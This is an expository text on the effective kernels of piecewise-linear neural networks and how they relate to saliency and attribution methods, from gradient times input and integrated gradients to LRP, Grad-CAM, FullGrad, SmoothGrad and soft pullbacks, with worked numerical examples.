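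In *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses with deep neural network models*, Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to recordings from the auditory cortex of neurosurgical patients who listened to speech. They found that the kernel can change in three ways: its weights can grow or shrink while its shape stays the same, it can shift in time so that it follows the same piece of sound into the past, and its shape can change.

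Each kind of variation was measured separately, the first by the spread in the kernel's overall size. For changes of shape, the kernels were aligned in time and collected in one matrix, whose singular values were then computed. If all the kernels have the same shape, one singular value dominates, and the more the shapes differ, the more evenly the singular values are distributed. All three kinds of variation differed between primary auditory cortex and the areas beyond it.

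Stephen David's group took a related approach with ferrets. In *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits in auditory cortex* (2024), Wingert, Parida and colleagues computed a neuron's kernel at every moment of a large set of natural sounds, then applied principal component analysis to the kernels. Two to ten components typically accounted for 90% of the variance between kernels. A new model that received only the sound's projections onto these components predicted the neuron's activity nearly as well as the full network, so these few components retain most of what the network uses. The kernels describe the fitted network, and they describe the neuron only as far as the network predicts its activity.

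### Why these kernels are readable

In all these cases, we know what the output represents, either a pixel at a known place or the measured response of a neuron, so we can tell what a sensible kernel would look like. For denoising and enlarging, most of the relevant information is also close to the output pixel, and the kernel is a small, compact picture.

Mohan and colleagues measured the effective bias, the constant term, in ordinary denoisers with bias terms. It was small at the noise levels used in training, but at higher levels it grew sharply and the denoising got worse. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues also found small effective biases in networks that enlarge images, but not in classifiers.

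Training a denoiser discourages erratic kernels. If a kernel has weights a₁, a₂ and so on, the noise it leaves in the output pixel has variance σ² Σ aᵢ². An equal average over 25 pixels reduces the noise variance to σ²/25. Large weights that alternate in sign between neighbouring pixels would amplify the noise and increase the training error.

A classifier's output lacks this direct relation to the image. Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, show what its gradient means in a model that both denoises and classifies noisy images. The gradient of a class's log-probability is

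(D(y, c) − D(y)) / σ²,

where D(y) is the denoised image and D(y, c) is the image that the model produces when it also knows the class c. Whatever the two denoised images have in common cancels out, including most of the recognisable picture if they are similar. The gradient contains only the details that knowing the class would add.

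## What do effective kernels mean for spatial attributions?

The effective kernel of a class score gives the change in the score per small change in each pixel, whereas most attribution maps are meant to divide the score itself among the pixels. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) call the first local attribution and the second global attribution, and note that the two tend to highlight different pixels in practical networks.

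### Gradient times input

Multiplying each effective weight by its pixel value gives such a division. In the three-layer example, the image is (3, 1, 2, 0) and the effective kernel is (1, −1, 2, −2). The products (3, −1, 4, 0) sum to the network's output of 6. This map is known as gradient times input, because the effective weights of a ReLU network are the gradient. Without biases, the sum is exact for every class score and every feature-map value before its activation. For colour images, *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) adds up the three colour shares at each pixel, which leaves the total unchanged.

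The last pixel has a weight of −2, but its share is zero because its value is zero. The output still depends on this pixel, since raising its value to 0.1 lowers the output to 5.8. A zero in the map can therefore mean either that the output does not depend on the pixel or that the pixel is black.

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) collects these maps in one matrix with a row for each class, a column for each input value and a last column for the effective bias. Each row sums to the score of its class. Armenta proves that, away from the boundaries of affine regions, the matrix of a ReLU network depends only on the function the network computes near the image, not on how the weights encode it. For example, if one doubles all the weights and the bias that feed a ReLU unit and halves the weights that lead out of it, the unit's activation doubles but the matrix stays the same.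 Armenta does not claim that the shares are good explanations, and notes that one cannot recover a weight from the matrix where the input is zero.

### The choice of zero

Many networks do not receive pixel values on a scale where black is zero. Suppose one subtracts a fixed image m from every input and corrects the biases of the first layer to make up for it:

W₁x + b₁ = W₁(x − m) + (b₁ + W₁m).

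Every value after the first layer stays the same, so the slopes and effective kernels do too. The shares change, however, because each weight now multiplies a different number.

Subtracting 1 from every pixel in the example gives (2, 0, 1, −1). The first kernel, [1, −1], takes differences between neighbours, so the biases need no correction. The shares become (2, 0, 2, 2), which again sum to 6. The last pixel's share rises from 0 to 2, and the second pixel's from −1 to 0. Both maps are exact, but they measure contributions relative to different images, black in the first case and uniform grey in the second.

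The correction is usually not zero, and the shift moves part of the output between the pixels and the effective bias. For example, if a kernel averages four pixels with weights of 0.25 and their average is 0.6, the pixels supply the whole output when black is zero. After subtracting 0.5 from every pixel, the network behaves the same, but the pixels supply only 0.1 and the effective bias supplies 0.5, or 83% of the output.

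*Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) gives examples from photographs, using a related method that also multiplies by the input. When a person wears dark sunglasses, the map highlights the area around the glasses instead of the glasses. Preprocessing only changes which pixel values the map suppresses. If pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, as is typical for ImageNet classifiers, middle grey becomes zero, and the maps fade on grey objects.

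### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a method that makes the reference image explicit. The user chooses a baseline x′, often a black image, and follows the straight line from x′ to the image x. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines the share of pixel i as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In a piecewise-linear network, the gradient at each point is the effective kernel there. Integrated gradients averages these kernels along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the image x, then multiplies the average elementwise by x − x′. The resulting attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

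For a bias-free ReLU network and a baseline of zero, the points on the line are the images αx. Dimming an image leaves its effective kernel w unchanged, so the average is wᵢ and the share is xᵢwᵢ, which is gradient times input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove a more general version in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. If F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for every positive α and some k of at least 1, integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by k. They use the result to save time, since integrated gradients normally takes about 20 to 300 gradient calculations and a bias-free network needs only one.

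With biases, the kernel can change along the line. If the first layer of the example has a bias of 0.5, its middle value is 0.5 − α, so the middle gate closes halfway along the line.

| Part of the line | Effective kernel |
|---|---|
| α below 0.5 | (1, 2, −1, −2) |
| α above 0.5 | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Average | (1, 0.5, 0.5, −2) |

Multiplying the average by the image gives (3, 0.5, 1, 0). These shares sum to 4.5, which is the output for the image (7.5) minus the output for a black image (3). Gradient times input still gives (3, −1, 4, 0), with 1.5 left over as the effective bias. The second pixel lowers the output according to gradient times input but raises it according to the averaging method.

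Averaging the effective kernel along a line from a baseline to the input helps where the gradient at the input is zero. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the effective weight is zero, so gradient times input attributes none of the output of 1 to x. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes all of it to x, because the effective weight is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2.

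The drawback is that images with the same effective kernel can get conflicting maps. Srinivas and Fleuret show this with a two-input function whose value jumps at the boundary between two regions. The output of a ReLU network cannot jump, but a continuous function can have the same problem. One example is x₂ + ReLU(2x₁ − 2), whose weights are (2, 1) wherever x₁ is above 1. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives shares of (1, 1.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (6, 4) at (4, 4). The second input seems more important at (1.5, 1.5) and the first at (4, 4), although the output is twice as sensitive to the first input at both points. This happens because integrated gradients attributes the effective bias of −2 to the first input, which matters more when the inputs are small.

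The proof above requires a baseline that is zero after preprocessing. A black image is not zero if preprocessing subtracts an average colour, so integrated gradients with a black baseline generally differs from gradient times input even in a bias-free network. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) describe a black baseline as standard practice in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They also report that averaging gradients along the line removes only some of their noise, and that imperceptible changes to an image can still alter the map drastically.

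### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output without calculating a gradient. It treats the output value as an amount of relevance to distribute. The basic rule divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to the unit's value.

In the bias-free example, the output of 6 is the sum of the two second-layer values, 2 and 4, so each value's relevance equals the value itself. The first is 1·2 + 2·0, so all its relevance goes to the first value of the first layer. The second is 1·0 + 2·2, so all its relevance goes to the third value of the first layer. In the first layer, the first value is 3 − 1 = 2 and has a relevance of 2, so it passes on 3 and −1. The third value is 2 − 0 = 2 and has a relevance of 4, so it passes on 4 and 0. The resulting map is again (3, −1, 4, 0).

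The chain rule explains this. Suppose a unit has the value z before its activation and a after it, and its relevance is a · g, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to a. An input h with weight w receives the fraction hw/z of this relevance, so it receives h · w · (a/z) · g. In a ReLU network, a/z is the slope of the activation at z, so w · (a/z) · g is the gradient that reaches h through this unit. Summing over all the units that h feeds into gives h times the gradient of the output with respect to h. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, down to the pixels.

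The result requires that the quotient a/z equal the derivative of the activation, as it does for ReLU and leaky ReLU, that z include the bias, and that the rule not add a stabiliser, a small number ε that prevents division by values near zero. With a smooth activation, the quotient is the frozen factor instead of the derivative, so the basic rule gives the pullback times the input. Any biases absorb part of the relevance, and Armenta notes that the shortfall is exactly the effective bias.

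Other LRP rules depart from the effective kernel. The αβ rule assigns relevance to positive and negative contributions separately, then multiplies it by α and −β respectively. With α = 1 and β = 0, it ignores negative contributions. The map for the example is then (2, 0, 4, 0), which still sums to 6 but assigns no relevance to the second pixel, whose effective weight is −1.

The usual condition for preserving the total, α − β = 1, is sufficient only if every unit that passes on relevance has contributions of both signs. Several units in the example have only positive contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1, the map is (16, −8, 32, 0), which sums to 40.

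### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution method sends a value backwards through the network's own kernels, as calculating an effective kernel does, but it handles the ReLUs differently. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues point out that an effective kernel uses the gates from the forward pass, whereas deconvolution applies a new ReLU to the backward values, which sets the negative ones to zero.

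```
                             deconvolution      effective kernel
start at the output          1                  1
back through K2 = [1, 1]     1   1              1   1
at the ReLUs                 1   1              1   1
back through K1 = [1, 2]     1   3   2          1   3   2
at the ReLUs                 1   3   2          1   0   2
back through K0 = [1, -1]    1   2  -1  -2      1  -1   2  -2
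```

No backward value in the example is negative before the last step, so deconvolution closes no gates. It gives [1, 2, −1, −2], the kernel that the network would have if every gate were open. Its dot product with the image is 3 + 2 − 2 − 0 = 3 instead of 6.

Guided backpropagation combines the two rules and keeps a backward value only if it is positive and the gate was open. This gives the correct kernel in the example. But if the third layer subtracts its inputs, with K₂ = [1, −1], the output is 2 − 4 = −2 and the effective kernel is (1, −1, −2, 2). Guided backpropagation discards the negative branch at the first ReLU in the backward pass and gives (1, −1, 0, 0), which yields +2 on the same input.

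Lim and colleagues write that both methods use the ReLU to counteract the effects of negative weights. This often makes the maps look cleaner, but the network did not apply these weights to the image. Softened gates, which the next section covers, also lose the exact sum.

### Grad-CAM and the position of a feature

Grad-CAM computes gradients back to a late feature map, usually the last one, rather than to the pixels. It averages the gradient of the class score over all positions of each channel and multiplies the channel by that average. It then adds up the channels, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image.

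An attribution can stop at an intermediate layer and still add up exactly to the class score, provided that later biases are counted. Grabska-Barwińska shows that, in a ReLU network, the score equals the sum of any layer's activations times their gradients, plus the contributions of the biases in later layers. In the bias-free example, the second layer's values 2 and 4 both have a gradient of 1, so the map at this layer is (2, 4), which sums to the class score of 6.

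Grad-CAM's averaging can break this sum. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a variant, HiResCAM, that corrects for this. If a classifier only averages its last feature map over all positions and then applies one linear layer, every position has the same gradient and Grad-CAM's averaging changes nothing. This probably explains why the two methods had nearly identical scores in Zhang and Günther's ImageNet comparison in *FAME* (2026).

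The stretching causes a separate problem because it places each value over the pixels beneath its cell of the feature map. In the example, stretching (2, 4) over four pixels puts half of the larger value on the last pixel, which contributed nothing. In a deep network, a late cell's receptive field can cover the whole image, so the pixels that matter may be far from the cell.

Zhang and Günther tested this by choosing one cell and changing the image in up to 500 small steps until the cell's channels were close to zero. The pixels that changed most were the ones the cell depended on. In a ReLU network, the first step follows the sum of the effective kernels of the cell's active channels, and later steps use the kernels of the altered image.

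For a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet-101's last feature map depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, and others depended on large areas of the body and background. For a face, the top row of cells in two deep recognition networks depended mainly on the centre of the face. In a shallower network, the cells depended on areas closer to their own positions. These examples show that cells can depend on distant pixels, but one photograph and one face are too few to establish how often they do.

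Zhang and Günther also applied their method to class scores, using 5,000 ImageNet images. Removing the 10% of pixels ranked highest by their pixel-level map reduced the network's performance more than removing the 10% ranked highest by Grad-CAM, with a score of 0.43 against 0.27. Grad-CAM was slightly ahead when they removed 50% of pixels, so the coarseness of its map matters less when large areas are removed.

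### How much of a class score comes from the pixels?

Gradient times input distributes only the part of a score that comes from the effective kernel. In 2019, Navarrete Michelini and colleagues measured the other part, the effective bias, for 100 ImageNet images.

| Classifier | Average share of the effective bias |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.1% |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 84.3% |
| VGG-19 | 85.5% |
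| Inception v3 | 91.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 95.0% |

They write that the share rises with the classifier's accuracy, but ResNet-152 is more accurate than VGG-19 and has a lower share. In their longer list of networks, the pattern holds only within the VGG and SqueezeNet families. They also used the formula for the effective bias to separate the layers' contributions to it. In VGG networks without batch normalisation, most of the contribution came from early layers and from those just before the fully connected ones. With batch normalisation, the largest contribution came from just before the fully connected layers.

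These percentages depend on which input value counts as zero. The classifiers expect images with an average colour subtracted, and a different convention would give different percentages for the same networks. A large part of each score may also be common to all classes, and that part would not affect which class scores highest.

A later measurement avoids the second problem by using the difference between the two highest scores. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports it for small ResNet-20 networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. In networks with batch or instance normalisation, biases made up most of the difference. The paper therefore proposes networks without biases.

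Grabska-Barwińska instead set all the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers. This destroyed the performance of most of them, including all those with batch normalisation, which made them sensitive to the change. The exceptions were AlexNet, CaffeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and two versions of InceptionV1. Of these, only CaffeNet lost more than 1% of its accuracy.

For VGG-19, this seems to conflict with a bias share of 85.5%, but biases can supply much of a score without being necessary for the right answer. Computing the share keeps the slopes of the original image, whereas removing the biases changes the slopes and hence the effective kernel. The two studies also used different trained copies of the network, which may account for some of the gap.

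Networks can also be trained to work without biases. Grabska-Barwińska gradually reduced the biases to zero while training continued. VGG-16 recovered all of its performance and ResNet-50 more than 99%. Hesse and colleagues also found that removing biases had a surprisingly minor effect on accuracy.

For a photograph of a gazelle, the bias-free ResNet-50 gave a score of 20.2, and at every layer the activations times their gradients summed to that score. The original network gave a score of 18.3, but at many layers the sum was negative. Grabska-Barwińska suggests that biases let a ReLU unit carry an inverted signal. For example, when x is between 0 and 10, a unit can compute 10 − x, and the next layer can multiply this by −1 and add a bias of 10 to recover x. The unit's activation times its gradient is then x − 10, which is negative, and the bias brings the total back to x.

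Removing the biases made ResNet-50's signed maps more accurate but did not improve the network's best maps. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that completeness is not essential for interpretability. Many different maps can sum exactly to the network's output, so an exact sum checks only the arithmetic.

### Pixel discussions and pixel votes

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues tried to assign the bias contributions to locations in the image. They took the biases that passed through open gates in each layer, propagated them backwards through the frozen network to the pixels, and added them to gradient times input. They then rescaled the map so that it summed to the class score.

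The rescaling is necessary because sending a bias backwards does not preserve its contribution. With the first-layer bias of 0.5 in the three-layer example, the biases contribute 1.5 to the output. Sending the two biases that pass through open gates back through [1, −1] gives (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which sums to zero. Adding this to (3, −1, 4, 0) gives a map that sums to 6, which has to be multiplied by 1.25 to reach the output of 7.5. The total is correct only because of this rescaling, so it is not evidence that the biases are in the right place.

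On photographs, the resulting maps looked almost random. Neighbouring pixels often had opposite signs, and the largest values did not always lie on the object. The researchers called the maps "pixel discussions", likening the opposite signs to a disagreement about the score.

Calculating a map for every label and assigning each pixel to the label with the highest value there gave a clearer picture. The pixels assigned to the winning label were mostly on the object, such as a cougar's distinctive features or a whole vehicle. Assignments to other labels often made sense too. In one photograph, the pixels assigned to "digital clock" lay on a square plug that looked like one. After a successful adversarial attack, which adds faint noise to change the predicted label, pixels were no longer assigned to the correct label, but few were assigned to the new one.

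*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the image to every class score doesn't change the training loss, which depends only on differences between scores. The addition can, however, change each score's gradient arbitrarily. Comparing labels is a sound way to remove this effect, because the addition changes a pixel's value by the same amount for every label.

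However, the network adds up contributions instead of counting votes, so the votes do not determine the prediction. If three pixels contribute 1, 1 and −5 to one label and nothing to another, the first label gets two of the three votes but has the lower score. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues describe voting as the strategy that classifiers use, but their evidence is a set of example images.

### Full gradients

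Srinivas and Fleuret leave the bias contributions where they arise. Their full-gradient decomposition consists of gradient times input for the pixels and gradient times bias for every bias at every position:

f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ.

In the three-layer example with a first-layer bias of 0.5, the gradients at the three first-layer positions are 1, 0 and 2. Multiplying them by the bias gives the bias map (0.5, 0, 1). The entries of this map and the pixel map (3, −1, 4, 0) sum to the output of 7.5. The biases include the constants from batch normalisation, which Srinivas and Fleuret found were often much larger than the ordinary biases.

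They argue that a single map of the pixels cannot do the same job. An affine function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, but a map has only D numbers. If the map is constant throughout each affine region, two different functions must sometimes share a map, so the map isn't enough to recover both outputs. Such a map can follow the effective kernel or account for the whole output, but in general it can't do both. Bias-free networks avoid the problem because their constant is always zero.

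Each bias map is the size of a feature map, and a deep network has thousands of them. To combine them into one picture, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the image and add up all the maps. The resulting picture, FullGrad, no longer sums to the score. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) adds that FullGrad leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position.

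FullGrad did well in the original tests. On ImageNet, blacking out the pixels it ranked lowest changed a VGG-16 network's output less than doing the same with any competing method. On CIFAR-100, removing the pixels it ranked highest and retraining the network reduced accuracy the most. But a version that kept the signs worked better for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3, and Srinivas and Fleuret advise choosing the processing to suit the task.

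Later comparisons are mixed. Grabska-Barwińska found that maps based on hidden activations were better than maps based on biases, and that the bias map of VGG-16's last convolutional layer was strongest around the edges of the image. In Zhang and Günther's tests, the maps from a full-gradient method overlapped with object outlines more than those from any other method at all three thresholds, but the method was not the best at finding the few pixels that mattered most.

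The bias maps also depend on how a network encodes its function. Near x = 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 5) − 5 both compute x. The first has no biases, while the second has bias contributions of 5 and −5, which cancel when summed, but not if one takes their absolute values first. Both networks have the same total effective bias, as Armenta's theorem requires, but they divide it differently among their layers.

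### Gradients and relevance as one backward process

Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, while LRP divides the output among the pixels. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives both from games between two players, plus and minus, who move backwards through a ReLU network from the output to the pixels. It builds on Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's result that a ReLU network's output equals the value of such a game.

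In the game for gradients, the player to move can stop or continue at each ReLU. Continuing is better than stopping only if the value before the ReLU is positive, so optimal play reproduces the gates. A player who continues moves to a random input of the unit, chosen with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight. If the weight is negative, the opponent takes the next turn. Each move also multiplies the importance of the route by the sum of the absolute weights, to undo the division that turned the weights into probabilities.

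In the bias-free example, the game reaches the third pixel with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The multipliers are 2, 3 and 2, so this route contributes a weight of 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/6 = 2. Routes that end on plus's turn give the four pixels the weights (1, 0, 2, 0), and those that end on minus's turn give (0, 1, 0, 2). Subtracting the second list from the first gives the effective kernel (1, −1, 2, −2). The two lists contain more information than the kernel, because they show when a zero weight comes from positive and negative paths that cancel.

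The αβ rule comes from a second game, in which the players choose where to go and receive a small reward for keeping their choices random. At the standard setting of this reward, they choose each input with a probability proportional to its contribution, separately for positive and negative weights. A contribution is a weight times an activation, so the players' routes depend on how strongly the units responded to the image, whereas in the game for gradients the image only determines where the players stop.

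Changing the game's rules yields new attribution methods. Reducing the reward for randomness concentrates the map on the strongest routes. With settings chosen for locating objects, a larger share of the map lay inside the object's outline than with any competing method (0.685 against 0.613 for the best competitor on VGG-16, and 0.719 against 0.711 on ResNet-50). Established LRP rules did better on both networks when the test measured how quickly the score fell as the highest-ranked pixels were removed. The paper describes its theorems as representations and acknowledges that a network does not determine which game should be used to explain it.

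## Why are the kernels of image classifiers hard to read, and can that be changed?

The effective kernel of a class score is exact, but it usually looks like coloured noise. Denoisers with ReLUs have kernels that look like sensible averages, so the piecewise-linear form cannot be the only reason. Proposed explanations involve the network's gates, depth, strides, pooling layers and training. The kernels also have one regular feature, which follows from the number of paths between a pixel and the output.

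### Why the weights are largest near the centre

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, start with a stack of n single-channel layers with stride 1, no activations, and kernels whose weights are all 1. In one dimension, the kernel [1, 1] corresponds to the polynomial 1 + t, and combining n copies gives (1 + t)ⁿ. The effective weights are the binomial coefficients, such as [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] for four layers. Three layers with the kernel [1, 1, 1] give [1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1]. In two dimensions, each effective weight is the product of its horizontal and vertical weights, so the centre pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 paths through three 3-by-3 layers.

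With more layers, these numbers approach a bell curve. Dividing every weight of a width-k kernel by k makes the weights sum to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities. A path from the output back to the image then takes one random step per layer, of 0 to k − 1 pixels with equal probability. A pixel's effective weight is the probability that the n steps end there. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent steps approximately follows a normal distribution. Each step has a variance of (k² − 1)/12, so the standard deviation of the sum is

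√(n(k² − 1)/12).

For 20 layers with k = 3, the standard deviation is 3.7 pixels, while the receptive field is 41 pixels wide. The middle 15 pixels hold about 96% of the weight. In two dimensions, a patch covering 13% of the receptive field's area holds about 92% of the weight. With 80 layers, the receptive field is almost four times as wide, but the bell curve is only twice as wide.

Real kernels have weights of both signs. For random weights with an average of zero, Luo and colleagues show that the variance of the effective weights has the same bell shape. ReLUs don't change this shape if their gates open at random, independently of the weights. In experiments with random networks, the region of influence grew roughly with the square root of the depth, as predicted. Training widened it. In a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel, it grew from about 100 to almost 150 pixels across,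 within a receptive field 505 pixels wide.

The bell describes the typical size of the weights, but not their signs or how they vary from image to image. A small, concentrated kernel should be easier to read than a spread-out one. But many classifiers average their last feature map before computing the class scores, so a class score's kernel is a sum of overlapping bells from all over the image.

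### Gates that remove part of a pattern

A closed ReLU gate removes a unit's whole contribution to the kernel, even if the unit's value is only slightly below zero. Satkiewicz and colleagues illustrate this with a score that adds the outputs of two ReLU units. Suppose one unit has the weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and detects the left half of a pattern, and the other has the weights (0, 0, 1, 1) and detects the right half. If their values are 2 and 0.1, the kernel of the score is (1, 1, 1, 1). If the second value falls to −0.1, the kernel becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), so it loses half of the pattern although the image has hardly changed. Max pooling has a similar effect when two values in a window are nearly equal.

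*SmoothGrad* (2017) demonstrates such instability in a trained classifier by changing an image gradually along a short straight line. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the classifier labelled every image on the line correctly. But the derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably along the line.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) also describes a rival hypothesis, that noisy maps faithfully describe what the network does. Both hypotheses can be true. The kernel is exact for its own image, and Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. But if the kernel differs greatly between two images that look the same, a person cannot learn much about the object in them from the kernel's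 details.

### How depth could multiply the effect

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2017 that gradients decorrelate with depth. The random-weight model of Luo and colleagues shows how this could happen. Suppose half of all gates are open, and moving to a nearby image flips a random fraction f of the gates in each layer. A fraction 1 − f of the open gates stays open, so each layer multiplies the correlation between the two images' kernels by 1 − f. If 5% of gates flip, the correlation is 0.60 after 10 layers and 0.08 after 50.

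Skip connections slow this decay because they carry part of the gradient past the gates. In a trained network, the gates also depend on the weights, so the calculation does not measure how quickly real kernels decorrelate.

### Grids from strides and pooling

A convolution with a stride above 1 multiplies neighbouring pixels by different kernel weights. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with stride 2 and a 2-by-2 kernel that has three weights of 1 and one of −1. Each pixel gets only one of these weights, so the gradient of the summed output forms a regular grid, with −1 at one pixel in each 2-by-2 block and 1 at the other three. A grid can appear even if all weights are equal, because a 3-by-3 kernel with stride 2, for example, covers some pixels four times, others twice and others only once.

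*Saliency strikes back* (2023) tested pooling and stride in ResNet-50 by measuring how much of the gradient consists of fine, rapidly alternating patterns. Max pooling produced more of these patterns than average pooling, which even reduced them compared with the convolutional layers. Increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made no significant difference. Max pooling therefore has better experimental support as a cause than the size of the stride, although having a stride above 1 may still matter.

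### Training does not reward readable weights

Training discourages erratic kernels in a denoiser, but a classifier only has to separate the classes, and the best weights for that need not resemble any object. Suppose the object in class A looks like (1, 1). A linear classifier can separate it from (1, 0) using only the second pixel, with weights (0, 1), and from (0, 1) using only the first, with weights (1, 0). The weights therefore depend on what the other class looks like, even when the object in class A stays the same.

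*B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) demonstrates this with clusters of points and then tests it in image classifiers. They trained the same architecture with increasing pressure on the weights to align with the input. As the pressure rose, the effective kernels looked more like the objects, and their contributions fell more often on the correct part of the image. This is good evidence that training matters, and one of the remedies below is based on it.

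### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many copies of an image, each with different random noise added. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) describes this average as an estimate of the expected gradient over inputs near the original image. In a ReLU network, this expected gradient is the average effective kernel of the nearby images.

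In the bias-free two-layer example with the image (3, 1, 2, 0), the first-layer values are 2, −1 and 2. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 to each pixel gives these values a standard deviation of 1, because each is the difference of two pixels. A value of −1 then becomes positive in Φ(−1) = 16% of the copies, where Φ is the function that GELU uses as its gate. A value of 2 stays positive in 98%. With enough copies, the kernels approach these averages:

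| Position | Exact kernel | Average kernel | Exact output | Average kernel × original image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | [1, −1, 0] | [0.98, −0.66, −0.32] | 2 | 1.64 |
| Second | [0, 2, −2] | [0.16, 1.80, −1.95] | 4 | 3.75 |

The average kernels change smoothly with the image, but they no longer reproduce the output.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) proves a link between SmoothGrad's averaging and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, for networks with one layer. For deeper networks, it reports only that SmoothGrad and replacing the ReLUs with softplus give similar-looking maps. Both methods make a map harder to manipulate through small changes to the image.

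It is less clear how closely the average represents the original gradient. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) says that a faithful representation is not guaranteed. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe smoothing as a trade-off because methods produce cleaner maps by explaining a surrogate of the network. They call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap".

### Softening the gates in the backward pass

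Soft pullbacks, the method of Satkiewicz and colleagues, approximate such an average without sampling. The forward pass is unchanged, so the network's prediction stays the same. In the backward pass, each ReLU multiplies the signal by Φ(z/τ) instead of 0 or 1, where z is the recorded value before the ReLU and τ is a temperature that controls the softening. At z = −1, the multiplier is 0.16 if τ = 1 and 0.05 if τ = 0.6, instead of 0.

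In the two-layer example, τ = 1 gives exactly the average kernels in the table above because each path passes through only one gate. In deeper networks, a path's contribution depends on a product of gates, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the gates vary independently. Satkiewicz and colleagues assume this independence as an approximation. They consider it less plausible for attention and layer normalisation, so they leave gates that are already smooth unchanged.

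Max pooling also gets a soft version, which shares the backward signal among all values in the window in proportion to exp(z/τ). With τ = 0.3, values of 2.0 and 1.8 receive 66% and 34% of the signal, whereas ordinary backpropagation sends all of it to the 2.0.

### How well do soft pullbacks work?

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, VGG-11 and PVT, a vision transformer. They used τ = 0.6 for ReLUs and τ = 0.3 for max pooling. Their main metric, infidelity, checks whether a map e predicts how the score s responds when random values replace patches of the image. If I is the change to the image, infidelity is the average of

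(e · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))².

Focus uses mosaics of several images and measures how much of the map falls on the images of the target class. The table gives the averages for ResNet-50.

| Metric | What it measures | Gradient | Soft pullback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | Squared error in predicting score changes | 83.3 | 6.0 |
| Focus (higher is better) | Concentration on the target class in a mosaic | 0.634 | 0.746 |
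| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Whether greying out regions with larger map values lowers the score more | 0.241 | 0.389 |
| Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) | Whether randomising pixels with larger map values changes the score more | 0.275 | 0.420 |
| Max sensitivity (lower is better) | Largest relative change in the map after small changes to the image | 0.952 | 0.119 |

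The softened kernel predicts the score better in the infidelity test, even though the effective kernel is exact, because the test replaces whole patches and so takes the image far outside its affine region. For changes small enough to keep every slope and pooling choice, the exact kernel would predict the score without error. Satkiewicz and colleagues also rescale each map before calculating infidelity, so the metric does not test whether the map has the right overall magnitude.

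They compared pullbacks with gradients in four procedures: a single backward pass, SmoothGrad, FusionGrad (which also adds noise to the network's weights), and an iterative method. With three networks and five metrics, this made 60 comparisons. Pullbacks did better in 46 and worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. Five of the seven worse results were on monotonicity correlation. On the two convolutional networks, pullbacks did better in 33 of 40 comparisons and worse in three. All three worse results came when SmoothGrad or FusionGrad averaged the pullbacks, so averaging and softening together may smooth too much.

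Varying the temperatures tests the hard-gate explanation most directly. On ResNet-50, lowering the ReLU temperature from 0.6 to 0.3 raised infidelity from 6.0 to 25.5. Making the max pooling almost hard again, with τ = 0.01, left infidelity nearly unchanged at 5.8 but raised max sensitivity from 0.119 to 0.332. The ReLU gates therefore account for most of the gradient's infidelity in this network, while hard pooling makes the maps less stable.

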